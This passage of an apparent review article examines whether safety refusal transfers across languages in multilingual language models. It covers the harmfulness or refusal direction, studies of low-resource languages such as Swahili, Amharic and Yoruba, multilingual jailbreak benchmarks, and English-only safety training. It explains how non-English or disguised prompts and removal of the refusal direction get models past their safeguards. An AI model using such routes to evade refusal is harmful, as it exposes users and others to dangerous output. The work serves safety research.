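### Why languages meet in the middle

Doshi and colleagues offer an explanation of this pattern based on their invented languages, which share the upper levels of a tree of rules but not the lower ones. In their main experiments, the tree has four levels. The top symbol expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, and so on until there are 16 words. Every symbol has four possible expansions, and the sentence generator picks one at random. To make a translation pair, the generator builds the upper part of the tree once, then completes it separately with each language's lower rules.

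The best possible way to predict the next word in such a language is belief propagation. It first works up the tree, using the words so far to estimate which symbols produced them. It then works back down, using those estimates to find which symbols, and finally which words, are likely to come next. As a loose analogy, a reader of "the dog chased the" works up to the idea of a chase, then down to a noun for something dogs chase.

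With four levels, this takes three steps up and four down. The steps nearest the input and output depend on one language's rules, while those in the middle depend on the shared rules. If a transformer carries out the steps in successive layers, translations should have the most similar hidden states in the middle layers, though not identical ones, because the model still needs language-specific details to produce the next word. Transformers trained on the invented languages fitted these predictions well, and their hidden states closely tracked the estimates that belief propagation would compute.

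The theory also explains why distant languages match less well. Languages whose rules differ at three levels share fewer of the middle steps than languages whose rules differ at only one. Similarity also fell when Doshi and colleagues reduced one language's share of the training text. Multilingual models show a similar decline for languages with a smaller presence online.

The theory made one new prediction, that translations would look more alike in the middle layers once details carried forward from earlier layers were removed, because those details can hide the shared part. Doshi and colleagues tested this by subtracting from each layer whatever a linear formula could predict from the layer before. This made translations more alike across most layers in two real models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, for both English–Romanian and English–Polish. The result gives the theory some support beyond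 the invented languages it was built on.

### Mixed sentences and translated sentences

So far, the theory explains only shared geometry. A model could still record its estimate of a shared symbol in separate sets of dimensions for languages A and B, and a detector trained on language A would then find nothing in language B.

The two languages came to share coordinates only if some training sentences mixed them. To measure how much mixing was needed, Doshi and colleagues replaced each language-specific part of a sentence with its counterpart in the other language with probability ε. A detector trained on one language worked in the other if the number of training sentences P was above a threshold proportional to 1/ε. If the model needs a million sentences when ε is 1%, it needs ten million when ε is 0.1%. They argue that a model learns to link pieces of the two languages only when they appear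 together in training, which happens about εP times in P sentences. With no mixed sentences, adding more text did not produce substantial transfer.

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, found that training on translated sentences made little difference to how well a model linked two languages. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, about 80% English and 20% Finnish. Sentences paired with their translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text.

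All four models represented English and Finnish similarly in the middle layers. The correlation between translations peaked at about 0.7 in each model. Close to 60% of the neurons in layers 14 and 15 showed almost no preference for either language, regardless of how much translated text the model had. The models with translations had somewhat fewer neurons that were moderately specific to one language. For English, the number fell from 3,448 without translations to 3,201 with 5% translated text.

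The correlation measure is unaffected by any linear map between the languages, so it cannot show whether they share coordinates. In another test, which comes closer to showing this, Leino and Tiedemann computed a direction that separates Finnish from English and added it to the hidden states while the models continued 200 English stories. The models switched to fluent Finnish and partly kept to the story, so the Finnish output drew on hidden states computed from English text.

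A separate language model graded how well the continuations fitted the stories, from 1 to 4:

| Continuation in Finnish | No translations in training | 5% translations |
|---|---|---|
| Of the story in Finnish | 2.90 | 3.03 |
| Of the story in English, with the added direction | 2.32 | 2.46 |
| Loss | .58 | .57 |

The loss was almost the same in the two models. Translations seemed to help only during the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, when the loss was lowest in the model with 5% translations and highest in the one with none.

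This appears to conflict with Doshi and colleagues' findings, since the model trained without translations still seems to share coordinates across languages to some extent. One likely reason is that English and Finnish share names, numbers and some borrowed words, while the invented languages have no words in common. Leino and Tiedemann also point out that language filters may have let some translations through.

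Accidental mixing could be enough, because the threshold depends on the total amount of mixed text. If one token in 10,000 comes from a passage that mixes English and Finnish, 200 billion tokens include 20 million tokens of mixed text. Making a few per cent of the data deliberate translations might then add little to what the model can already learn. For a language with only 10 million tokens online, the same rate gives 1,000 tokens of mixed text. If the theory holds for real languages, adding mixed text should help most in low-resource languages, which neither study tested.

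## Whether harmfulness is a shared concept, and whether refusal follows from it

The middle layers of a multilingual model represent simple concepts such as *book* in much the same way across languages. The argument for transfer assumes that harmfulness is one of these shared concepts (premise 4) and that safety training ties refusal to the concept rather than to English wording (premise 5). Researchers test both premises using the harmfulness direction, and their results seem to conflict, most sharply for Swahili and Amharic.

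### The harmfulness direction

To find the direction, researchers give a model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the hidden state at the end of each prompt in one layer. If μ_H is the average hidden state for the harmful prompts and μ_N the average for the harmless ones, the direction is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / |μ_H − μ_N|

and the harmfulness score of a prompt with hidden state h is s = h · v. In an invented example with two dimensions, the harmful average is at (6, 5) and the harmless one at (2, 2). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v is (.8, .6). The harmful prompts then have an average score of 7.8 and the harmless ones 2.8, and a new prompt at (5, 5) scores 7.

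Any average difference between the two sets of prompts affects the direction. If the harmful prompts are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, the direction partly measures the difference between commands and questions. It also mixes recognising harm with preparing to refuse, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful English prompts and few harmless ones. Some researchers therefore call it the refusal direction.

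The subtraction also removes any constant difference between the languages. In Dumas and colleagues' formula, h = c + l, every Finnish prompt has the same language part l, which cancels when researchers subtract one Finnish average from the other. Finnish and English could therefore have the same harmfulness direction even if every Finnish prompt scored lower along it than its English translation. Parallel directions are good evidence for premise 4, but a model that refuses only above a certain score could still answer harmful Finnish requests.

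### Nearly parallel directions in safety-trained languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction for each language. They kept only the harmful prompts that the model tended to refuse. The directions were nearly parallel across languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, their similarity peaked around layer 12 of 32, which fits the earlier evidence that representations of different languages converge in the middle layers.

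The direction also affects behaviour. When the researchers removed it from the hidden states, models refused far less in every language, and when they strengthened it, models refused more. This worked whether they derived the direction from English, German, Chinese or Thai. These results are causal evidence for the mechanism behind premise 5, since refusal in several languages depends on the same internal signal. They don't establish that English training alone produced that signal, because the developers may have included safety examples in some of the other languages.

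Yoruba, the language with the least text of the 14, was the exception. All three of the main models answered most harmful Yoruba prompts, and strengthening the direction reduced this only partly. Wang and colleagues blame weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured it with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to prompts in its own group and b the average distance to the other group. Averaged over all prompts, it is near 1 for tight groups that are far apart and near 0 for groups that overlap. The table sets these scores beside the share of harmful prompts that each model refused.

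| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: separation | .50 | .22 | .23 | .24 | .32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: refused | 98.1% | 96.5% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: separation | .39 | .24 | .20 | .21 | .29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: refused | 90.4% | 86.5% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 26.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B: separation | .31 | .29 | .28 | .28 | .23 |
| Gemma 2 9B: refused | 99.6% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 43.4% |

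The explanation works for Gemma but not for the other two models. In Llama, harmful and harmless prompts are further apart in Yoruba than in German, yet the model refuses 97% of harmful prompts in German and 17% in Yoruba. The silhouette score uses every dimension of the hidden state, so harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts could be well separated along dimensions that don't affect refusal.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

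Yoruba was the only low-resource language in the study, so the results can't show whether it is typical of such languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the study on a larger Qwen model (14 billion parameters) and added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik.

| | English | Belarusian | Yoruba | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
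| Harmful prompts refused | 95.1% | 75.3% | 38.5% | 12.1% | 8.0% |
| Separation (silhouette) | .36 | .17 | .09 | .05 | .07 |

The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, and removing or strengthening the English direction changed refusal in Belarusian almost completely. At the layer used for these tests, the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to the English one (cosine about −.01), and the Tajik direction also diverged from it. Neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affected refusal, even in its own language. Ivanova concludes that the universality found in 2025 is a matter of degree.

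The weak Bashkir and Tajik directions could partly result from the method. It discards harmful prompts that the model is unlikely to refuse, and the model refuses only about one Bashkir prompt in ten, so few are left to average. The choice of layer also matters. Ivanova used layer 30, where the method worked best for English. Bashkir matched English best at around layers 35 to 40 and Tajik at around layers 20 to 25, so the languages may share the concept at different depths.

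Strengthening the English direction raised refusal of harmful prompts from 12% to 59% in Bashkir and from 8% to 57% in Tajik. The direction can therefore trigger refusal in these languages too, but most harmful prompts do not activate it strongly enough.

Tajik is closely related to Persian, and speakers of the two can largely understand each other, but Tajik is written in Cyrillic. A smaller Qwen model refuses 67% of harmful prompts in Persian. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and scoring methods differ, but it makes the amount of text and the script likelier causes of the Tajik result than any difference in how Tajik speakers think about harm. The study covers only three new languages, though, and relies on machine translations. Ivanova checked these using knowledge of related languages and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

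### Failure to represent and failure to act

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have represented it as harmful, or may have done so and answered anyway. The reply alone isn't enough to tell which. In the first case, premise 4 would be false for Swahili, while in the second, premise 4 would still hold but the link to refusal described in premise 5 would fail.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to determine whether models fail to recognise harmful prompts in low-resource languages, or recognise them but fail to refuse. They extended the 2025 dataset to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The models refused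 only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so they had not simply stopped following instructions.

The team then computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together and used it to score prompts in all 23. The team measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives .5. Most languages scored above .85, and even the worst results in low-resource languages were far above chance. The models often failed to refuse harmful prompts that this direction ranked correctly.

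However, the scores were lower in low-resource languages. Harmful prompts still tended to score above harmless ones, but many fell short of the range in which models refuse. Cut-offs chosen on high-resource languages often misclassified low-resource prompts in Qwen and Llama, but one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language were often enough to find a better cut-off. Raising the scores restored refusal in many cases, although low-resource languages needed a larger increase.

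These findings support the explanation that models fail to act on information they have about harm, though the paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. Aziz and colleagues conclude that many of the failures can't be explained by a complete lack of such information, and they accept that some languages may need better representations. A related direction, which distinguishes a model's usual assistant persona from other ways of behaving, shows a similar pattern. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found that models' normal hidden states lie further along this direction in high-resource languages.

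The results for the two languages that matter most here differ greatly between models:

| | Swahili: harmful refused | Swahili: harmless refused | Amharic: harmful refused | Amharic: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.9% | 9.0% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% | 0.8% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.2% | 1.0% | 72.7% | 14.4% |

In Amharic, Qwen refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones, so its few refusals did not depend on whether a prompt was harmful. Gemma, which is about the same size, refused most harmful prompts in both Swahili and Amharic, so the problem is not inherent in either language.

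A third possibility is that the model doesn't understand the request. Aziz and colleagues used another language model to score replies, and told it to count garbled or irrelevant ones as non-refusals. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of harmful prompts in African languages, counts such replies separately. It found that switching from English to an African language mainly increased the number of these replies, while harmful answers became more common in only some models. Amharic had many more garbled or irrelevant replies than Hausa. Qwen's 4.4% refusal rate in Amharic therefore does not mean that it gave useful answers to the other 95.6% of requests.

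A further experiment by the team fits this. The team trained a classifier on hidden states, including 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in Amharic, and raised the harmfulness score of any prompt the classifier flagged. In Qwen, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful Amharic prompts, but Qwen still failed to refuse more than half of all the harmful prompts. A model that can't write a coherent Amharic reply may be unable to write a coherent Amharic refusal.

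Refusal rates in these languages also depend on how the replies are scored. On Yoruba versions of the same 572 harmful prompts, Qwen refused 26.0% in the 2025 study and 43.5% in the later one. The earlier team had translated the replies into English and used a different classifier. People who checked 600 of the later study's judgements agreed with 92.5% of them, and most of the errors were replies wrongly counted as refusals.

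### The English signal in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), points the other way. The team studied Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, using questions from Do-Not-Answer, a set of English prompts that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these questions to produce a literal version of each. They then wrote a localised version, which kept the harmful intent but took a form that people in their community would naturally use.

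For English and for each African language, the team subtracted the average hidden state on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones. Calling these differences r_en and r_lang, it computed how much of the English signal each language retained:

retained signal = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

This figure is the cosine between the two differences multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. A language could therefore have a low figure because its difference points in another direction from the English one or is shorter. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine was .46 and the Swahili difference was .59 times as long as the English one, which gives 27%. The table shows the results for literal translations at layer 16, with those for localised prompts in brackets.

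| | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% (1.9%) | −0.6% (−2.9%) | −7.4% (−7.7%) | 3.7% (2.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% (−7.6%) | −1.6% (−3.7%) | 27.3% (27.7%) | 5.8% (4.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2% (0.5%) | 1.0% (−2.2%) | −1.1% (−2.3%) | 8.6% (6.6%) |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, every figure is below 10%, and half are negative. A negative figure means harmful prompts score lower on the English direction, on average, than safe ones. Oppong and colleagues see this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least for these languages.

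Localising the prompts made little difference by comparison. It lowered the retained signal in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than about three percentage points. The team also compared the literal and localised differences with each other and found cosines of .95 to .996, which it takes as a sign that the model represents the two versions alike. Part of that similarity comes from subtracting the same average for safe prompts in both cases. If the literal prompts averaged (10, 1), the localised ones (10, −1) and the safe ones (0, 0), the cosine would be .98. If the safe prompts averaged (9, 0) instead, the differences would be (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine would be 0, although neither set of harmful prompts had moved. The high cosines may therefore reflect only how far the safe prompts were from both harmful sets.

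### Why a weak signal can still separate prompts

A retained signal below 10% sounds incompatible with an AUC above .85, but the two measure different things. The retained signal depends only on the gap between two averages. The AUC also depends on how widely individual prompts spread around those averages. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, and the averages are g apart, then

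AUC = Φ(g / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose that in English harmful prompts score 10 on average and harmless ones 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. In another language, the harmful average falls to 1 while the harmless average stays at 0. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.4, the AUC is Φ(1.77), so a random harmful prompt still outscores a random harmless one about 96% of the time. But almost no harmful prompt reaches 5, so the model answers nearly all of them. A cut-off of 0.5 would classify most prompts correctly. Aziz and colleagues describe this pattern.

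If the spread were 4 instead of 0.4, the same gap would give an AUC of only .57, little better than guessing. Oppong and colleagues do not report the spread, so their small positive values, such as 8.6% for Twi in Qwen, are compatible with either good or poor separation.

The same distinction applies to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. It found that harmful prompts are less clearly separated from harmless ones in low-resource languages than in English, and that the size of this shortfall correlates strongly with how often models answer harmful prompts. It concluded that insufficient separation causes these failures to refuse, and used the shortfall to guide further training. But a smaller margin does not always mean a worse ranking, as in the invented example, where the margin shrank by 90% while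 the ranking stayed 96% correct. Both groups could be right that harmful and harmless prompts move closer together in low-resource languages, and disagree mainly about whether to call that a failure of representation.

### Swahili and Amharic in both studies

If the gap is negative, however, the formula gives an AUC below .5 no matter how small the spread is. For Swahili in Qwen, a retained signal of −1.1% turns the English gap of 10 into −0.11. With a spread of 0.4, harmful prompts would outscore harmless ones only about 42% of the time. For Amharic in Llama (−7.4%), with the same spread, they would do so only about 10% of the time. A few extreme prompts could distort an average, but they are unlikely to account for six negative values out of twelve. A weak signal therefore can't reconcile these results with good separation in the same languages, so the two studies must have measured different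 things.

They share two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but differ in most other respects:

| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 15 in Qwen, 10 in Llama | 16 in both |
| Reference direction | Ten high-resource languages together | English only |
| Harmful prompts | Translations from three English test sets | Do-Not-Answer questions, corrected by native speakers |
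| Harmless prompts | The same English instructions, translated | A different source for English than for each African language |

The difference in layers can explain little of the disagreement for Qwen, because the two studies used neighbouring layers. It could matter more for Llama, where they used layers 10 and 16, which are far enough apart for the kind of shift that Ivanova found in Bashkir.

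The choice of reference direction could change the sign of some results. Wang and colleagues found that directions from high-resource languages are nearly parallel, so a combined direction should be close to the English one. But when two directions are almost at right angles, even a small change can flip the sign of their cosine. The cosine of −.02 for Swahili in Qwen corresponds to an angle of 91 degrees. If the combined direction were 20 degrees from the English one, its angle to the Swahili difference could be anything from 71 to 111 degrees, which would allow a cosine of up to .33. A change of sign is less plausible for Amharic in Llama, where the cosine is −.15.

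The harmless prompts are the likeliest cause. Oppong and colleagues took their safe English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, those in Amharic, Hausa and Swahili from collections of instructions called Aya, and those in Twi from a set of translated sentences. The difference between harmful and safe prompts in each language is therefore roughly

r_lang = effect of harm + effect of the source,

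where the second term covers differences in topic, length and style between Do-Not-Answer and the safe prompts. That term varies from one language to the next. If harm contributed 10% of the English signal to the Swahili figure, and the change of source contributed −11%, the result would be −1%, even though the model represented harm in Swahili along the English direction.

This doesn't explain everything. The safe prompts for Hausa and Swahili came from the same multilingual collection, but Llama retained 27% of the signal in Swahili and a negative amount in Hausa. That contrast probably reflects a real difference between the languages, although the two sets of prompts are not translations of one another. Native speakers also judged Llama's refusals comparatively better in Swahili. In the other study, the model refused more harmful prompts in Swahili than in Amharic.

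The translated dataset may have exaggerated how much languages share a concept of harmfulness, whereas the other study's mismatched sources may have hidden a shared concept. The translated dataset's harmful prompts come mainly from sets of harmful commands, and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. These sources differ in topic and style as well as harm, and they differ in much the same way in every language because the prompts are translations of the same originals. A direction that partly measured style would therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili too.

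### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested for that exaggeration. They trained a linear classifier on hidden states from English prompts only and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions. In the hard test, they came from XSTest, a set in which harmless requests use alarming words, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. These are the AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B in six of the ten languages:

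| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | .99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | .93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | .79 |
| Swahili | .99 | .79 |
| Amharic | .98 | .56 |

A near-perfect score on the easy test is evidently weak evidence that harmfulness is a shared concept. On the hard test, the score for Amharic was close to chance (95% confidence interval .50 to .60), and the score for Swahili was well above chance but far below the score for English. Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, gave nearly the same results, with .77 for Swahili and .55 for Amharic.

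Differences in prompt length helped in the easy test, where a classifier that used only length reached .69, compared with .53 in the hard test. Poor translation could have made the hard test harder, because the difference between a harmful request and a harmless look-alike may depend on one word. Balani and Panda checked this by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same translation score, but from the easy test to the hard one, the AUC fell by .21 in Telugu and by only .04 in Arabic and .02 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in Telugu. Amharic had the worst translations, which could explain part of its drop.

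Another possible cause is the number of tokens per word. Telugu and Amharic words are split into many tokens, and once the statistical analysis included this, the effect of a language's resource level was no longer significant. But Qwen splits Hindi words into about as many tokens as Amharic words, and Hindi's AUC fell by only .07. Nine languages are too few to separate these influences.

The study has weaknesses. It used layer 13 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one because those layers worked best in English, so the tests differ in layer as well as prompts. The paper also describes XSTest confusingly, at one point calling both parts safe, although its counts match the 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts in the published set.

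A classifier trained on English can fail in Swahili even if the model distinguishes harmful from harmless Swahili prompts along another direction. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained a separate classifier within each of 18 languages. For every harmful prompt, they made a harmless version with the same structure and length by replacing the harmful phrases. The AUC was at least .85 in the three better-resourced of their four language groups, one of which includes Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC approached chance in the late layers.

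If these results are comparable, Qwen holds more information about harm in Swahili than an English rule can use. It would then have a concept of harm in Swahili, but its coordinates would only partly match those in English. The comparison is rough because a classifier trained in Swahili can learn which Swahili words appear in the harmful versions without learning a general concept of harm. The same study found that harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in Swahili than in the other languages it grouped with Swahili, which included Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi.

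For Swahili, the evidence favours a partly shared concept of harmfulness that often fails to trigger refusal. For Amharic, Qwen probably shares only a coarse distinction between obviously harmful and obviously ordinary requests, and it probably fails to refuse some harmful requests because it doesn't understand them. Premise 4 is much safer to assume for French or Belarusian, where an English rule or direction transfers well.

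### An experiment to settle the disagreement

One experiment could distinguish between the explanations for Swahili and Amharic. Researchers would use the same models as both studies and the same prompts in every language, pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. Native speakers would check that both keep their meaning in translation. At every layer, researchers would then compare the English direction, the combined high-resource direction and a classifier trained in the language itself. They would test the classifiers on topics and wording not used in training, so that memorising words could not improve the results.

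Before interpreting a failure to refuse, they would also need to check that the model understood the request, for example by asking neutral questions about its content. For prompts that it understood but did not refuse, the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Classifier trained in Amharic | Classifier trained in English |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't represent harm in Amharic | Poor | Poor |
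| It represents harm, but in different coordinates | Good | Poor |
| It represents harm in shared coordinates but doesn't act on it | Good | Good |

Reporting the gap, the spread and the AUC together would show whether a weak signal was still usable. If the model represents harm in the same coordinates across languages, raising other languages' harmfulness scores to the English range should restore refusal of harmful prompts without making the model refuse harmless look-alikes.

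Recomputing the retained signal for the four African languages with safe prompts translated from the English set would take much less work. If the negative values disappeared, the mismatched sources would be the likely cause. If they remained at every layer, it would be hard to defend the claim that models detect harm in these languages but fail to act on it, at least for an English-based measure of harm.

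## What English safety training carries over to other languages

If premise 5 is correct, safety training ties refusal to the concept of harm rather than to English wording. A model given safety training in English should then refuse a harmful request just as reliably in any other language it understands.

### How large the gap is

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, and used it to test ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models were three times as likely to give a harmful answer in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

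That gap has since nearly closed in several leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 13 newer models. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 24.5% of the prompts in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and to 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The table shows how much higher the low-resource figure was for eight of the models.

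| | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Model size does not explain the differences. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and a large gap, while Gemma 2, with 9 billion, has a gap of only 0.7 points. But Aziz and colleagues found that some small open models do much worse in low-resource languages.

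Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran a much larger test. They gave the MultiJail prompts to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, each a model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words. They ran every prompt ten times and collected 1.9 million replies. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which fits the 2023 result. But 22 configurations gave more harmful answers in English than in low-resource languages. Across the Grok configurations, the rate of harmful answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

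The 22 configurations represent fewer than 22 models. They consist of all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations, and two of the five Claude configurations. Most models appear with four different settings, so the Grok results probably come from four models and the DeepSeek results from one.

One possible explanation is that the models did not understand the Bengali prompts and so gave harmless but useless replies. Zhang and colleagues checked the Grok replies and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2%, too few to explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the MultiJail prompts, which were written in English, may have lost some of their force in translation. The team found the same reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts, XSafety, although eight GPT configurations now showed it and eight of the Grok ones no longer did. XSafety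 also relies on translation, so this result can't fully rule out the second explanation.

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues tested 14 models on English prompts and their Korean translations. On a harm score from 0 to 100, the models scored about 10 points lower in Korean. Many of the prompts disguised the request, for example as role play. When the researchers reduced each prompt to a plain request, the gap became small in closed models and reversed in open ones, which scored higher in Korean. This suggests that some of the apparent safety in Korean came from disguises that worked less well in translation.

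None of these comparisons shows what English training alone achieves, because OpenAI, for example, may also have given GPT-5.2 safety training in Swahili.

### Separating the causes of a harmful answer

A model can fail on a Swahili prompt because it is weak on safety generally, because the request is hard to recognise as harmful in any language, or because something goes wrong specifically in Swahili. A simple failure rate mixes these causes. Zhang and colleagues separated them with item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate how able students are and how hard questions are at the same time. In their version, the models are the students and the prompts are the questions:

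P(safe reply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = α [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

In the first bracket, θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts this for the language. In the second, β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

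In an invented example, α is 1, a model has a θ of 2 and a prompt has a β of 0. In English, z is 2 and the model replies safely 88% of the time. If δ is −.2 and γ is .3 in Swahili, z falls to 1.5 and the rate of safe replies falls to 82%. If the prompt also has a τ of 2.5, z is −1 and the rate is only 27%. The first drop reflects a mild weakness across the whole language, while the second points to a problem with one prompt, which someone can inspect.

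The replies alone do not determine how to divide the difficulty between γ and τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to assume that most values of τ are close to zero, and they fixed the scale using 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all ten languages. If many prompts in a language had the same specific problem, the method could wrongly count it as general difficulty.

By this measure, 44% of the remaining prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. In low-resource languages, the same model also more often refused a prompt on one attempt and answered it on another, so testing each prompt only once can give misleading results.

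The largest language-specific gaps tended to involve theft, property crime and weapons, while the gaps for discrimination were smaller. This is surprising because Lewis and colleagues found that concrete words match better across languages than abstract ones. But a request about theft often depends on the name of a tool or technique, and a model can learn the Swahili for *car* without learning the word for *hot-wire*.

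Models that refused one kind of harmful request usually refused the others too. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a single mechanism handles most refusals, which would fit the evidence for a refusal direction. The pattern could also arise without a single mechanism, because a developer that works hard to prevent one kind of harm probably works hard to prevent the rest.

### Bad translations and harmless prompts

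Some of the apparent failures come from mistranslated test prompts. One MultiJail translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned "roofie a drink", which means to drug it, into "steal a drink". Explaining how to warm a car is harmless, but a model that does so has still answered a prompt that the test treats as harmful.

Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so about 11% were faulty. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, and its effect was concentrated in a few extreme cases. Six of the 50 largest gaps came from severe mistranslations, while about two badly translated prompts would be expected there by chance. Correcting these mistranslations would change the conclusions about particular prompts much more than the overall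 ranking of languages.

The English prompts also have faults. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A separate language model rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless, and a model gets credit for refusing these even though they are reasonable questions. The speakers also examined 30 accurate translations with large gaps and found that 12 involved something foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in it, which raises the separate question of what counts as harmful in that culture.

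### Training only in English

To test premise 5 directly, researchers need to control the training, and in 2024 they reported two encouraging results. Preference training on English examples alone made models write less toxic text in other languages. Reward models, which score replies so that another model can learn to produce better ones, could give useful scores in one language after being trained on people's preferences in another. Neither result shows that a model will refuse harmful requests. Other research from that year, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that this kind of training often helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones.

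*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested refusal in 12 European languages. The team started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that answered most harmful requests because other people had removed their refusal direction. It then trained them on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply was always a refusal. One version of each model trained on 2,889 English examples, and another trained on 2,889 examples in each of the 12 languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

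| | Before training | English only | All 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, six high-resource languages | 67.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 70B, six lower-resource languages | 68.7 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| 70B, Slovenian | 73.3 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| 8B, six high-resource languages | 59.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 8B, six lower-resource languages | 59.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 8B, Slovenian | 58.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The paper concludes that English training is not enough. This is true of the 70B model, which still answered a fifth of the harmful requests in Slovenian after English training. The version trained on all 12 languages had twelve times as much data as the English one, but the amount of data can't fully explain its advantage, because a version trained on the six high-resource languages had six times as much and still answered 11.1% in Slovenian. For the 8B model, however, English training did slightly better than the mixture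 in the lower-resource languages.

However, after English-only training, the 8B model's share of replies in the user's own language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English prevents the harm, but the user may not be able to read it. The 70B model kept replying in the user's language.

English training also removed most of the harmful answers in every language, which is strong evidence of transfer. But it is hard to say what was transferred, because the original Llama models had already had safety training. Deleting one direction from them may have left the rest of the safety mechanism in place. The English examples could then have reconnected a mechanism that already worked in Slovak, which is easier than creating a new one.

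The team also trained separate copies of the 8B model, each on a single language. The table's rows are the training languages, and its columns are the test languages.

| Trained on | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Czech | Slovak | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
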